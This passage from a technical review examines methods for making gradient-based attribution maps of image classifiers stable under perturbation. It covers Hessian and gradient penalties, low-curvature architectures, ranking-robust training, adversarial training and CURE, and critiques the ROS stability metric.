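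Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) attacked the attribution maps themselves in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. Their penalty, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian. It works with ReLU networks because it uses the closed form of the Hessian that Singla and colleagues derived from the logit gradients and class probabilities. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a much smaller one with a row and a column per class. For CIFAR-10, the smaller matrix is 10×10 instead of 3,072×3,072, and its largest eigenvalue can be computed without a search.

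It is less clear why lowering this eigenvalue should stop a map from changing direction. With two classes, the closed form accounts only for changes in the gradient's length, as explained earlier. Its one non-zero eigenvalue is $p_1p_2\|d\|^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the two logit gradients, so the penalty acts on the slope, weighted by how uncertain the network is. With more classes, other directions also matter, but in a confident network the largest eigenvalue often still corresponds to a direction close to the gradient.

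Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that could fill this gap, but it isn't true in general. It states that a limit on a network's slope also limits how quickly its gradient changes. The slope of $f(x)=\epsilon\sin(x/\epsilon)$ never exceeds 1, yet it goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of $\pi\epsilon$, which can be as short as we like. The case for SSR therefore rests on its experiments.

The experiment used ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks targeted the explanation maps of 500 images and could change each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 (out of 255). The table shows results for the attack meant to remove relevance from the 20 most important pixels. The published scores are areas under a curve over the four limits, divided here by three to give averages. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so lower is better. IG-NORM is a method that trains directly on the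 stability of Integrated Gradients.

| Training | Cosine distance, Gradient×Input | Cosine distance, Integrated Gradients | Rank correlation, Gradient×Input | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.62 | – | – |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

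Under attack, SSR reduced the damage to Gradient×Input maps by about a third and to Integrated Gradients maps by about 40%, though the perturbed maps still differed noticeably from the originals. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.9 did not make the maps more stable on every measure, and it cut training accuracy from 81% to 62%. IG-NORM's maps were far more stable, but that network classified only half of its training images correctly.

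The comparison with adversarial training is nearly worthless because the training perturbations were so small. Wang and colleagues stored pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 and limited the perturbations to a total length of 0.25. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 1 is a perturbation of length 1. They acknowledge that adversarial training produced much more stable maps when they rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1. They also tested a ResNet-50 that had undergone much stronger adversarial training on ImageNet. Its average cosine distance for Gradient×Input was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

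NeurIPS reviewers of *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) noticed related weaknesses. One objected that both rival methods were tested at a single setting, when a fair test would compare stability at equal accuracy over many settings. Another considered SSR much weaker than IG-NORM and not much faster, and a third pointed out that the results had no measure of variability. The final paper includes a preliminary test with eleven SSR networks.

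Wang and colleagues also found that a perturbation designed for one type of map can damage another. On 200 ImageNet pictures, they attacked only the plain gradient-based map of an ordinary ResNet-50. The average cosine distance was 0.34 for that map, 0.26 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for SmoothGrad. An attacker may therefore not need to know which method the user chose. Wang and colleagues conclude that smoother geometry makes such transfer less likely. But in this experiment they smoothed the explanation, not the network, so the result doesn't show that SSR has the same benefit.

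### Cost and scale

These penalties were all tested on small images. In 2026 Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several training methods on 224×224-pixel Imagenette images, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Training with an explicit penalty on gradient length took about four times as long as ordinary training. A Hessian penalty requires differentiating once more, so it would probably take even longer at the same scale.

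Softplus needs no extra passes, and Mehrpanah and colleagues tested it with a worst-case search, which the 2020 study did not do. Training ResNet-50 with softplus instead of ReLU reduced the average distance between original and attacked maps from 0.61 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. For ViT-B/16, the distance fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy from 67% to 63%. The network has to be trained with softplus. When they switched ResNet-50 to softplus after training, its accuracy dropped to 10%, chance level for ten classes.

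The gain for transformers may not carry over to standard vision transformers, because they already use a smooth activation where this baseline uses ReLU.

It is also uncertain whether the Hessian penalty is worth the extra computation. The gradient-length penalty made ResNet-50's maps about as stable as softplus did and raised its accuracy to 84%, without computing a Hessian. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not compare it with the Hessian penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra differentiation would make the maps more stable.

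## Curvature relative to slope

A network's Hessian norm can fall without its explanation maps becoming more stable, because scaling down the logits shrinks the gradients and the Hessian by the same factor. Suppose the gradients at two neighbouring images are $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 0.01 reduces the distance between the gradients from 14.1 to 0.14, but they remain at right angles and the predicted classes do not change.

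Joo, Jeong and colleagues used this scaling argument in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023) to criticise penalties on the Hessian norm and on the distance between neighbouring gradients. They trained small two-layer networks on artificial data with two classes and compared the logit gradients at two nearby points close to the decision boundary. The gradients pointed in very different directions with ReLU and differed less with softplus. Another softplus network was trained with maximum-entropy regularisation, which favours nearly equal class probabilities. Its two gradients were close together because they had become shorter, but their cosine similarity was low.

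Ordinary training discourages the shortcut of shrinking the logits, because less confident predictions raise the loss on correctly classified pictures. Maximum-entropy regularisation partly offsets that increase in loss, but a Hessian penalty doesn't. The 2020 experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that a Hessian penalty does more than shorten gradients, since it also raised PCC, which doesn't depend on the length of the map.

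### Aligning neighbouring gradients

Joo and colleagues measure the angle $\theta$ between the gradients at $x$ and $x+\delta$ by the cosine distance $\frac12(1-\cos\theta)$. It is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. For a small perturbation of length $r$, they prove that

$$\tfrac12(1-\cos\theta)\;\le\;\frac{r\,\|H(x)\|_F+O(r^2)}{\|\nabla g(x+\delta)\|},$$

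where $O(r^2)$ is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $r^2$. Rescaling the logits changes the numerator and denominator equally, so the shortcut no longer works. The bound is loose, because cosine distance grows with the square of a small angle while the bound grows only in proportion to $r$. For the function $x+\frac12y^2$ and a step of 0.1 along $y$ from the origin, the leading term gives 0.0995 and the true value is 0.0025.

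Their training method doesn't compute a Hessian. At each training step it draws a random perturbation $\delta$ for each picture and adds two penalties to the loss:

$$\lambda_{\cos}\cdot\tfrac12(1-\cos\theta)\;+\;\lambda_{2}\,\|\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)\|,$$

where $g$ is the logit of the correct class. The cosine penalty alone ignores length, so the gradient could shrink almost to zero at the edge of the region that the random perturbations cover and reverse just beyond it. The distance penalty discourages this. Joo and colleagues also found that too strong a cosine penalty could produce maps that highlighted edges whatever the picture. These maps were very stable and poor explanations.

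The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The noise column gives the average cosine similarity between Gradient maps before and after random changes of up to 16 (out of 255) to each pixel value. The insertion score is the average probability of the correct class, in percent, as pixels are restored to a blank image in the map's order of relevance. The next column gives the same score using the order from a map after a targeted attack.

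| Data and penalty | Accuracy | Similarity under noise | Insertion score | Insertion score, attacked map | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Hessian | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, distance | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, distance and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet-100, none | 79.0% | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 1 |
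| ImageNet-100, Hessian | 78.9% | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| ImageNet-100, distance | 78.0% | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 | – |
| ImageNet-100, distance and cosine | 78.0% | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 | 4.9 |

The combined penalty gives the most stable maps in less than half the training time of the Hessian penalty. But most of the gain under noise comes from the distance penalty, one of the criteria that Joo and colleagues criticise. On CIFAR-10, the distance penalty raises similarity from 0.724 to 0.908, and the cosine penalty adds only 0.023. The distance penalty may do better than the Hessian penalty because it compares gradients at points a visible distance apart, while the Hessian only describes the area very close to a picture.

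The gains against deliberate attacks are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, an attack lowers the insertion score by 9.1 points without a penalty and by 4.5 with the combined penalty. On ImageNet-100 the drops are 10.0 and 8.2 points, so the attack does nearly as much damage with the penalty as without it. Joo and colleagues also chose each method's settings to maximise similarity under noise, while allowing accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point, which makes every penalty look better in the noise column.

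### Limiting curvature through the architecture

Srinivas and colleagues control the ratio of Hessian norm to slope by changing the network's layers. Their reasoning is easiest to follow when every layer takes in one number and puts out one number. For two layers, $f(x)=f_2(f_1(x))$, the chain rule gives $f'=f_2'f_1'$ and $f''=f_2''(f_1')^2+f_2'f_1''$. Dividing the second by the first,

$$\frac{f''}{f'}=\frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\,f_1'+\frac{f_1''}{f_1'} .$$

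The relative curvature of the whole network is a sum over its layers, with each layer's own relative curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers below it. Linear layers have no curvature, and a softplus unit has a relative curvature of at most $\beta$. To keep the total small, a designer has to limit both $\beta$ and how much each layer can amplify its input.

Srinivas and colleagues extend this result to layers with many units, but their theorem doesn't hold in general. One counterexample is $f(x)=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)+\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(-x)$. At $x=0$, the slopes of the two units cancel, while their second derivatives add up to $\beta/2$. The relative curvature is therefore infinite, but the theorem gives a finite limit. The one-unit formula still motivates the design, which has four parts.

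The first is a modified activation. Ordinary softplus equals $\log 2/\beta$ at zero, which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, and stacking $n$ copies raises this to $\log(n+1)/\beta$. Centred softplus subtracts the offset:

$$s_0(t;\beta)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{\beta t}}{2}.$$

The activation function passes through the origin for every $\beta$, and it approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows and the straight line $t/2$ as $\beta$ shrinks. Each activation layer learns its own $\beta$ during training, so the network can become nearly linear wherever a sharp bend isn't useful.

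As with ordinary softplus, a small $\beta$ doesn't limit curvature if the weights grow to compensate. Spectral normalisation prevents this growth by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the layer can't lengthen any vector. But the network also contains batch normalisation, which divides each channel by a running estimate of its standard deviation and can scale the activations back up. When Srinivas and colleagues held batch normalisation to the same limit, training tended to diverge or fail. They instead let each batch normalisation layer lengthen a vector by at most a learned factor $\gamma\ge1$.

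The last part is a penalty on the learned parameters,

$$\lambda_\beta\sum_i\beta_i+\lambda_\gamma\sum_j\log\gamma_j .$$

The product of the $\gamma$ factors in the theorem can grow exponentially with depth. Summing their logarithms instead keeps the penalty manageable. The penalty depends only on the parameters, so training needs no second derivatives with respect to the input.

### How far the gradient can move

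Srinivas and colleagues also bound the change in the gradient relative to its original length. Here $f$ is the training loss, $r$ is the length of the perturbation, and $\mathcal C_{\max}$ is the largest normalised curvature within distance $r$ of the picture:

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\;\le\; r\,\mathcal C_{\max}\,e^{\,r\,\mathcal C_{\max}} .$$

The exponential appears because normalised curvature limits the slope's percentage growth per unit of distance, and this growth compounds. For a very short step, the right-hand side is close to $r\,\mathcal C_{\max}$.

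On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, the mean normalised curvature was 271 for an ordinary network and 25 for a low-curvature network trained with an additional gradient penalty. At $r=0.001$, the short-step formula gives gradient changes of about 27% and 2.5%, which could turn the gradient by at most 16 and 1.5 degrees. These figures are only illustrations, because the bound requires the maximum curvature near each picture and these curvatures are averages over test pictures.

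A perturbation of 0.001 is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record in one colour value of one pixel has length 0.004. At $r=0.1$, even a maximum curvature of 25 would allow the gradient to change by 30 times its length, so the bound is useless there.

Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to inputs, with length 0.001 to 0.1, and found that the gradient's relative change was about ten times smaller in the network with both methods than in the ordinary one. They did not search for perturbations designed to change the gradient.

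### The ResNet-18 comparison

The next table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. The ordinary network uses softplus with $\beta=1000$, which behaves almost like ReLU but has second derivatives. Slope, Hessian norm and normalised curvature are all computed on the loss and averaged over test images. The attack is meant to change the predicted class, not the map, and uses a perturbation of length 0.1.

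| Training | Slope | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 |
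| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 100 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 |

The ranking depends on the measure. The gradient penalty gives a lower Hessian norm than the low-curvature network, 777 against 1,144, but a higher normalised curvature, 89 against 70. Its Hessian norm is lower partly because its gradients are smaller. With VGG-11, another convolutional network, however, the low-curvature version had lower values on both measures on CIFAR-100, with a Hessian norm of 282 against 535.

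Softplus with weight decay reaches the same normalised curvature as the low-curvature network, without adding training time. The full design also seems more elaborate than this network needs, judging by tests of the separate components. The ordinary network has a normalised curvature of 271. Centred softplus alone reduced this to 57, and bounded batch normalisation alone reduced it to 66. Spectral normalisation alone raised it to 359, even though it accounts for most of the added training time. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that the batch normalisation layers compensated for it. They still recommend controlling every component, because in other architectures an unrestricted layer might undo the effect of the rest.

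Low curvature does little to protect the predicted class. Under attack, softplus with weight decay keeps 38.0% accuracy, hardly better than the ordinary network's 37.6%. Under a stronger attack, the two have accuracies of 24% and 22% respectively, compared with 50% for the gradient penalty. To change a prediction, an attacker has to raise the loss, and over a short distance the slope determines how fast it can rise. With a slope of 19.7, a perturbation of length 0.1 can raise the loss by about 2, which divides the probability of the correct class by about 7. With a slope of 8.9, the same perturbation can divide that probability by only about 2.4. A network with a stable gradient direction can therefore still be easy to fool if the gradient is large.

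### Why a penalty on slope lowers curvature

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with a penalty on the length of the loss's input gradient. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) motivates the penalty by arguing that a smoother gradient with fewer extreme values should make a network both easier to interpret and harder to fool, since many attacks use the raw gradient to construct their perturbations. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalty protected networks against perturbations designed to fool other networks and made the gradients easier to interpret. Attacks designed to fool the penalised networks also produced mistakes that human raters found more reasonable.

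In the ResNet-18 comparison, this penalty reduced the slope by a factor of 2.2 and the Hessian norm by a factor of 7.8. Because curvature fell more than slope, the penalty probably also made the gradient's direction more stable, even though the same change turns a short gradient more than a long one.

Srinivas and colleagues trace part of this effect to the form of the loss. The gradient of the loss is $J^\top(p-y)$, where $J$ is the matrix of logit gradients and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The softmax term of the loss Hessian contains $J$ twice. If training halves every logit gradient and leaves the probabilities unchanged, the slope halves and the softmax term falls to a quarter, so the ratio of that term to the slope also halves. The rest of the Hessian depends on the curvature of the logits themselves, which the low-curvature design reduces. This would explain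 why combining the two methods lowers normalised curvature to 25, well below either method alone.

The normalised curvature of the loss can fall without the explanation maps becoming steadier. In a two-class ReLU network, the gradient of the loss keeps a fixed direction throughout a linear region. If the correct class has probability $p$ and the two logit gradients differ by $d$, the slope is $(1-p)\|d\|$ and the Hessian norm is $p(1-p)\|d\|^2$, so the normalised curvature is $p\|d\|$. Shrinking $d$ lowers this number, so dividing by the slope doesn't cancel a rescaling of the logits. Some of the drop from 271 to 89 may therefore not reflect steadier maps.

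The factor $1-p$ may also explain a result that Srinivas and colleagues left for future work to explain. Slopes and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test pictures than on training pictures, but the normalised curvature of the ordinary network differed by only 2.5%. Networks are usually very confident about the pictures they trained on, which makes $1-p$ tiny and shrinks both the slope and the Hessian, but the factor cancels in their ratio.

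The 2026 worst-case search by Mehrpanah and colleagues is better evidence that a gradient penalty steadies direction, because it compared maps of equal length.

### Protecting the order of the features

People often look only at the few most relevant features in a map, and a small overall change to the map can replace many of them. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two perturbed versions of the same image. The map for one version is 0.10 away from the original map and keeps 92% of its 50 most important pixels. The map for the other is closer, at 0.07, but keeps only 36%.

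Their method works with the gap between two entries of the map, $h_{ij}=\partial f/\partial x_i-\partial f/\partial x_j$, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. Features $i$ and $j$ change places when this gap reaches zero. If $H_i$ and $H_j$ are the corresponding rows of the Hessian, the gap can shrink by at most $\|H_i-H_j\|$ per unit of distance. In 2024, Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, used this to show that the order of the two features can't change if

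$$\|\delta\|<\frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|},$$

with the maximum taken over the inputs near $x$. A gap of 0.1 that can shrink at a rate of at most 20, for example, survives any perturbation shorter than 0.005. This is another measure of curvature relative to the gradient, and rescaling $f$ does not change it.

Training on this ratio was unstable and hardly converged. Their method, R2ET, therefore adds two separate terms to the classification loss:

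$$-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\ \sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|,$$

where features $1$ to $k$ are the most important ones. The first term widens the gaps between these features and the rest, and the second slows the rate at which the gaps can close. Separating the two brings back the scaling problem. Lengthening the gradient widens every gap and enlarges the Hessian in the same proportion, which can lower the training objective without making the order any safer.

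The table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that remain in the top $k$ after an attack on their ranking. Bank and COMPAS are tabular data sets about people, with 18 and 16 features respectively, and $k$ is 8 for both. For the other data sets, $k$ is 50. The MNIST models compare pairs of digits, and the ADHD models compare pairs of brain networks.

| Training | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
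|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Hessian penalty only | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Wider gaps only | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET, both terms | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

Chen and colleagues argue that reducing the Hessian norm alone is not enough to preserve the order of the features. The results for Bank and COMPAS support this, since the Hessian penalty did slightly worse there than ordinary training. On MNIST, though, the Hessian penalty alone did almost as well as R2ET, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better. R2ET's advantage is clearest on ADHD. The scores for the two small tabular datasets look better than they are because, with 16 features and $k=8$, a random reordering would keep half of the top features on average.

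The measured stability of explanations also depends on the attack. On ADHD, an attack that maximised the distance between the maps left 81% of the ordinary network's top features in place, while the attack on feature order left only 45.5%. Testing with the first attack alone would have greatly overstated the explanations' stability.

Chen and colleagues also counted how many steps an attack needed to push the first feature out of the top group. For an R2ET network on COMPAS, this number correlated at 0.89 with the average gap around the input and at only 0.06 with the Hessian norm. The correlation with the gap is unsurprising, because the attack works by closing those gaps. The correlation with the Hessian norm is weak evidence about curvature relative to slope or to the size of the gaps, because it uses the plain norm and comes from a single network.

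The protection carried over to some other attribution methods. On MNIST, 90% of the top features in R2ET's Integrated Gradients maps remained among the top after the attack, compared with 83% for ordinary training. But on Adult, a tabular census dataset with 28 features, 72% remained with ordinary training and only 54% to 57% with the R2ET variants.

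## Adversarial training and training on the map itself

Adversarial training is the standard defence against small perturbations that change a network's prediction. It lowers input curvature, although it penalises neither the input Hessian nor the attribution map. In the ImageNet test by Wang and colleagues, adversarially trained networks also had more stable attribution maps.

### Why resisting the worst perturbation flattens the loss

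Write $\ell$ for the training loss, $y$ for the correct class and $\theta$ for the weights. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

Each step of adversarial training searches for the perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss and moves the picture back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

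A second-order approximation explains why this affects curvature. For simplicity, limit the total length of the perturbation to $r$. Let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, assumed positive, and $u$ its eigenvector. Then

$$\ell+r\,|\nabla\ell^\top u|+\tfrac12r^2\lambda\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell(x+\delta)\ \le\ \ell+r\,\|\nabla\ell\|+\tfrac12r^2\lambda .$$

The lower bound comes from stepping along $u$ or $-u$, whichever has a non-negative dot product with the gradient. To lower the worst-case loss, training has to reduce the loss at the unperturbed input, the slope or the curvature, and the curvature term matters more as the allowed perturbation grows.

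Adversarial training doesn't guarantee steadier explanation maps. Large negative eigenvalues of the input Hessian turn the gradient as fast as positive ones of the same size, but they don't raise the worst-case loss. Training can also meet its objective by shrinking the gradient, and a shorter gradient changes direction more easily.

### The measured fall in curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes curvature in ResNet-18 networks. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial pictures, then did the same for 10 epochs with a network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial pictures from other differences between training runs. They estimated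 all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian at 100 random test pictures by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart, so the estimate also picks up the kinks of a ReLU network.

The eigenvalues fell sharply on both datasets after adversarial training. The paper shows them only as curves, so their sizes have to be estimated from the axes. For CIFAR-10, the original network's axis runs from about −2 to 4, while the eigenvalues after adversarial training fit between about −0.04 and 0.06, so the largest ones probably fell well over tenfold. Only a few of the original network's eigenvalues were large, which was also true at the decision boundaries described earlier.

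The results of attacks on the predicted class also suggest flattening. With changes of up to 4 (out of 255) per pixel value, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% against a single gradient step and 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. One step now lowers accuracy nearly as much as twenty, which we would expect if the gradient at the original picture is still a good approximation throughout the allowed range.

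A third measurement, more directly relevant to attribution maps, is the average cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. It was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after. When the image moves along that eigenvector, only a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the gradient's change alters its direction, where $c$ is the cosine. On average, that fraction is at most 0.90 before adversarial training and at most 0.44 after. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce curvature and to leave the strongest remaining curvature in a direction that mostly changes the gradient's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not measure attribution maps, and they used the gradient of the loss, not of a logit.

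### The converse test: CURE

Lower curvature might be what makes these networks robust, or it might be a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature without adversarial pictures. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|},$$

with $h=1.5$ on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. This is the squared change in the gradient over a short step in a direction that tends to have high curvature. The penalty needs two backward passes, while a strong adversarial search needs around ten. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of 20 PGD steps and changes of up to 8 per pixel value.

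| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet-28×10 | Attacked, ResNet-18 | Attacked, WideResNet-28×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE recovers 83% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. The gain doesn't seem to come from hiding useful gradients from the attack. On the larger network, 100 PGD steps reduced accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients lowered accuracy less than PGD did.

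Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that low curvature drives the robustness. I think the experiment supports a weaker claim. Their theorem links curvature to robustness with the slope held fixed, but a network can also lower the CURE penalty by reducing its slope. In the later ResNet-18 comparison by Srinivas and colleagues, CURE more than halved the slope, and networks with low curvature but a large slope gained almost no resistance to attack.

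CURE's penalty can also miss curvature that changes the map. Suppose the loss near a picture is $x+10y^2$, one of the small functions used earlier. At the origin the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the penalty compares gradients along the $x$-axis. It equals zero because the gradient is constant there, yet a step of 0.1 along $y$ turns the gradient by 63 degrees. In practice, the Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian fell during CURE training, so the curvature did not simply move into other directions.

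### Adversarial training with a smoothed feature map

Bhusal and colleagues tested attribution maps directly in 2026, comparing ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an additional filter inside the network. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette.

The filter acts on an early feature map, the grid of values that a convolutional layer passes on. If $A$ is the feature map after the first block of layers, the network replaces it with

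$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G*A),$$

where $G*A$ blurs each channel with a 3×3 Gaussian filter and the learned 1×1 convolution mixes the blurred channels. The aim is to suppress rapid variation that would otherwise reach the input gradient. The unblurred map still passes through the first term, so the block can strengthen the smooth part of the signal but doesn't have to remove the rest.

The table gives the results. The Gini index measures sparsity, and ranges from 0 when every pixel has the same relevance to nearly 1 when a single pixel has all of it. For relative output stability (ROS), defined below, lower is better.

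| Data and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini, Gradient | ROS, Gradient | ROS, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with filter | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
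| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, with filter | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| Imagenette, with filter | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, clearly so on the two datasets with small images. It also increased the similarity, measured by SSIM, between maps computed before and after adding Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged. The filter increased this similarity further, especially on Imagenette. But adversarial training worsened ROS on all three datasets, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it trades one kind of stability for another.

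How much the filter helps depends on the dataset. For Gradient maps, it recovers about two thirds of the drop in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, it recovers only 0.01 of the 0.22 drop when placed after the first block, and placing it after the second or third block gives slightly worse scores than using no filter.

The Imagenette networks are a poor test of adversarial training. Training allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, but each search step was twice that size, so the search could do little more than jump between the limits. Accuracy fell by 25 points, and the network still classified only 12.2% of attacked pictures correctly.

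### What ROS measures

ROS comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. With $h$ for the map and $z$ for the vector of logits, it is

$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\,(h(x)-h(x'))/h(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)} .$$

The numerator is the percentage change in the map, with the division done entry by entry, and the denominator is the absolute change in the logits. Here $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The rationale is that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, so the ratio penalises a change in the map only if the output barely changed.

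That works for comparing attribution methods on one network, as Agarwal and colleagues intended, because all the methods share the same logits. Between networks, the denominator differs too, and steadier logits are enough to worsen the score. If we halve every logit of a network, each entry of the Gradient map also halves, so the percentage changes in the map stay the same. But the logit changes halve, so ROS doubles, even though the predicted classes and the rescaled maps do not change.

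A network can have steadier maps and still get a worse score. If a perturbation changes one network's map by 10% and its logits by 2, the ratio is 0.05. If the same perturbation changes a second network's map by only 5% and its logits by 0.5, the ratio is 0.10.

Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, so this could explain much of the reported trade-off. On CIFAR-10, logit changes only 9% smaller would raise ROS from 2.33 to 2.55 with no change in the maps. Agarwal and colleagues plot the logarithm of the score, and if the 2026 figures are also natural logarithms, the required reduction is 20%. On Fashion-MNIST the corresponding reductions are 16% and 88%, and an 88% reduction seems too large to come from steadier logits alone. Data on the logit changes would settle the matter, but Bhusal and colleagues do not report them.

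Sparsity also distorts the ROS score, because the numerator divides by the original entries. If both entries of the map $(0.5,\,0.5)$ change by 0.01, the percentage changes have a norm of 0.028. The same changes to the sparser map $(0.99,\,0.01)$ give a norm of 1.0, 35 times as large. Sparsity has the opposite effect on SSIM. Where both maps are close to zero, SSIM's stabilising constants push the score towards 1, so large empty areas count as agreement. A sparser map can therefore look more stable under noise by SSIM but less stable by ROS. Sparsity hardly changed on Imagenette, so this can't fully explain the results there.

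Using the relative change in logits as the denominator would at least remove the effect of rescaling. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes ROS as the input version of the metric with logits in place of inputs, which suggests a relative change, but the original formula uses the absolute change. Reporting the map change and the logit change separately would be even better.

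Scores may also vary between training runs, so I would not read much into differences of 0.1 or 0.2. Bhusal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mean filter in place of the Gaussian one. Their published formula sets the Gaussian's width from the image size, which makes it so wide that the nine weights of the 3×3 filter differ by no more than about 5%. If the code follows the formula, the two filters are nearly identical. Yet on Imagenette they scored 2.77 and 2.52 for Gradient maps, a larger gap than the one between ordinary and adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 score for Integrated Gradients with the Gaussian filter is 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another.

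### What people made of the maps

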